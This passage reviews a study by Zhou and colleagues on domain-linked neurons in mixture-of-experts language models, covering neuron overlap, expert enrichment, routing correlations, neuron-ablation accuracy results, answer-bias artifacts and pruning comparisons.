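A set of neurons selected using medical exam questions therefore reflects both medicine and the exam-question format. Format can't explain the whole difference, because overlap was still at least 40 percentage points higher within groups than between them when all the texts had the same format.

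Routing alone could also produce these results, since neurons gain importance when the router selects their expert more often. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by measuring importance per token processed. With this measure, the overlap was 49% to 64% within groups and 16% to 27% between them.

If only routing differed between domains, the neurons in an expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain, and only the number selected from each expert would change. Different groups in Qwen3-30B-A3B would then share 29% of their neurons, but the measured overlap was 16%. Domains therefore tend to rely on different neurons even within the same expert.

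The selected neurons are concentrated in a minority of experts. In each model, about a tenth of the experts held between 42% and 74% of a group's neurons. To test whether each domain favours its own experts, Zhou and colleagues kept only the neurons selected for exactly one group and computed an enrichment ratio:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons}}{\text{domain's share of the layer's exclusive neurons}}$$

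If 60 of an expert's 200 exclusive neurons are medical, and 10% of all exclusive neurons in the layer are medical, the expert's enrichment for medicine is 30% / 10% = 3. The expert is clearly enriched for medicine, even though 70% of its exclusive neurons belong to other groups.

For each group, 13% to 23% of experts were significantly enriched, and they held 66% to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. The router also tended to favour these experts on new texts from the group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they received 40% of the selections on their own group's texts and 14% on texts from other groups. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across models. (The paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71, which matches a version of the importance score without routing weights.) When importance was measured per token, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.38.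 Much of the original correlation therefore arises because frequent use counts towards importance, but not all of it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that an expert's neurons can change while the router keeps using that expert about as often. They compared successive versions of OLMoE saved during training, looking at one kind of text in one layer at a time. In 240 cases, no more than 5% of selections moved between experts, but the ranking of neurons changed noticeably. The same was true on new texts in 209 of these cases. Activation profiles averaged over those texts would have been nearly identical before and after, even though the neurons that contributed most had changed.

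### Removing a domain's neurons

To test whether models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the most important 10% for each group to zero and, for comparison, a random 10% of neurons. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last two tests use the multiple-choice group's neurons.

| Test | Unchanged model | Random 10% removed | Matching group's top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 87.2% | 84.1% | 0% |
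| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 0% |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 83.4% | 80.9% | 26.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.6% | 75.0% | 37.9% |

C-Eval and HellaSwag have four answer options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. In all six models, removing the code neurons reduced accuracy on two coding tests to 0.4% or less. The neurons with the highest importance scores matter far more than randomly chosen ones.

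The experiment does not show that the removed neurons matter only for their own domain. Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons, so the model without code neurons might also have failed at medicine. The removed sets included neurons important for several groups, and losing those could damage the model generally. General damage can look like a loss of coding ability. Removing a random 25% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons reduced its HumanEval accuracy to less than 1%.

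A better control would remove neurons that are equally important for another domain and test both altered models on both domains. Removing only the exclusive neurons would also help.

The Chinese exams give some evidence of more specific effects. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy on C-Eval from 84.4% to 37.4%, while removing those for ordinary Chinese text lowered it only to 76.8%. The large loss therefore depended more on the exam format or subject matter than on the Chinese language.

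Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Removing Qwen1.5-MoE's neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised its accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test, from 14.6% to 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the altered one mostly answered "yes" or "no". Prediction loss on ordinary text from each domain would be less sensitive to this kind of answer bias.

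### How mixed experts can produce domain-linked routing

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how a router can favour different experts for different domains even though the experts are mixed. The example below, with two experts and k = 1, shows how many neurons in each expert matter for only one domain and what share of each domain's tokens the router sends to that expert.

| | Law | Medicine | Code |
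|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in expert 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Neurons in expert 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Tokens sent to expert 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Tokens sent to expert 2 | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Long texts from the three domains would have distinguishable activation profiles. But if the domains were equally common, only 40% of expert 1's tokens would be legal. Different neurons in the expert would respond to legal and medical tokens, so it would process them differently. The hidden state determines both which expert runs and which of its neurons respond, so neither the router nor the expert needs a separate signal for the domain. Such experts are also compatible with superposed specialisation.

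Deleting expert 1 would remove 50 of the 70 law neurons, but also half of the medical neurons and 20 of the 70 code neurons. Deleting only the law neurons in both experts should reduce performance more on law and less on the other domains. Running both deletions on a real model, with controls matched for use, would test whether neurons are a better target than whole experts for removing knowledge of a subject.

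Pruning experiments offer indirect evidence, although their goal is to preserve all domains rather than remove one. Zhou and colleagues compared REAP, which removes whole experts, with pruning neurons across experts. With 75% of GLM-4.7-Flash kept, neuron pruning averaged 71.9 on 11 tests and REAP averaged 69.0, compared with 74.7 for the original model. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B kept, REAP did better, scoring 60.8 against 52.7 for the better version of neuron pruning.
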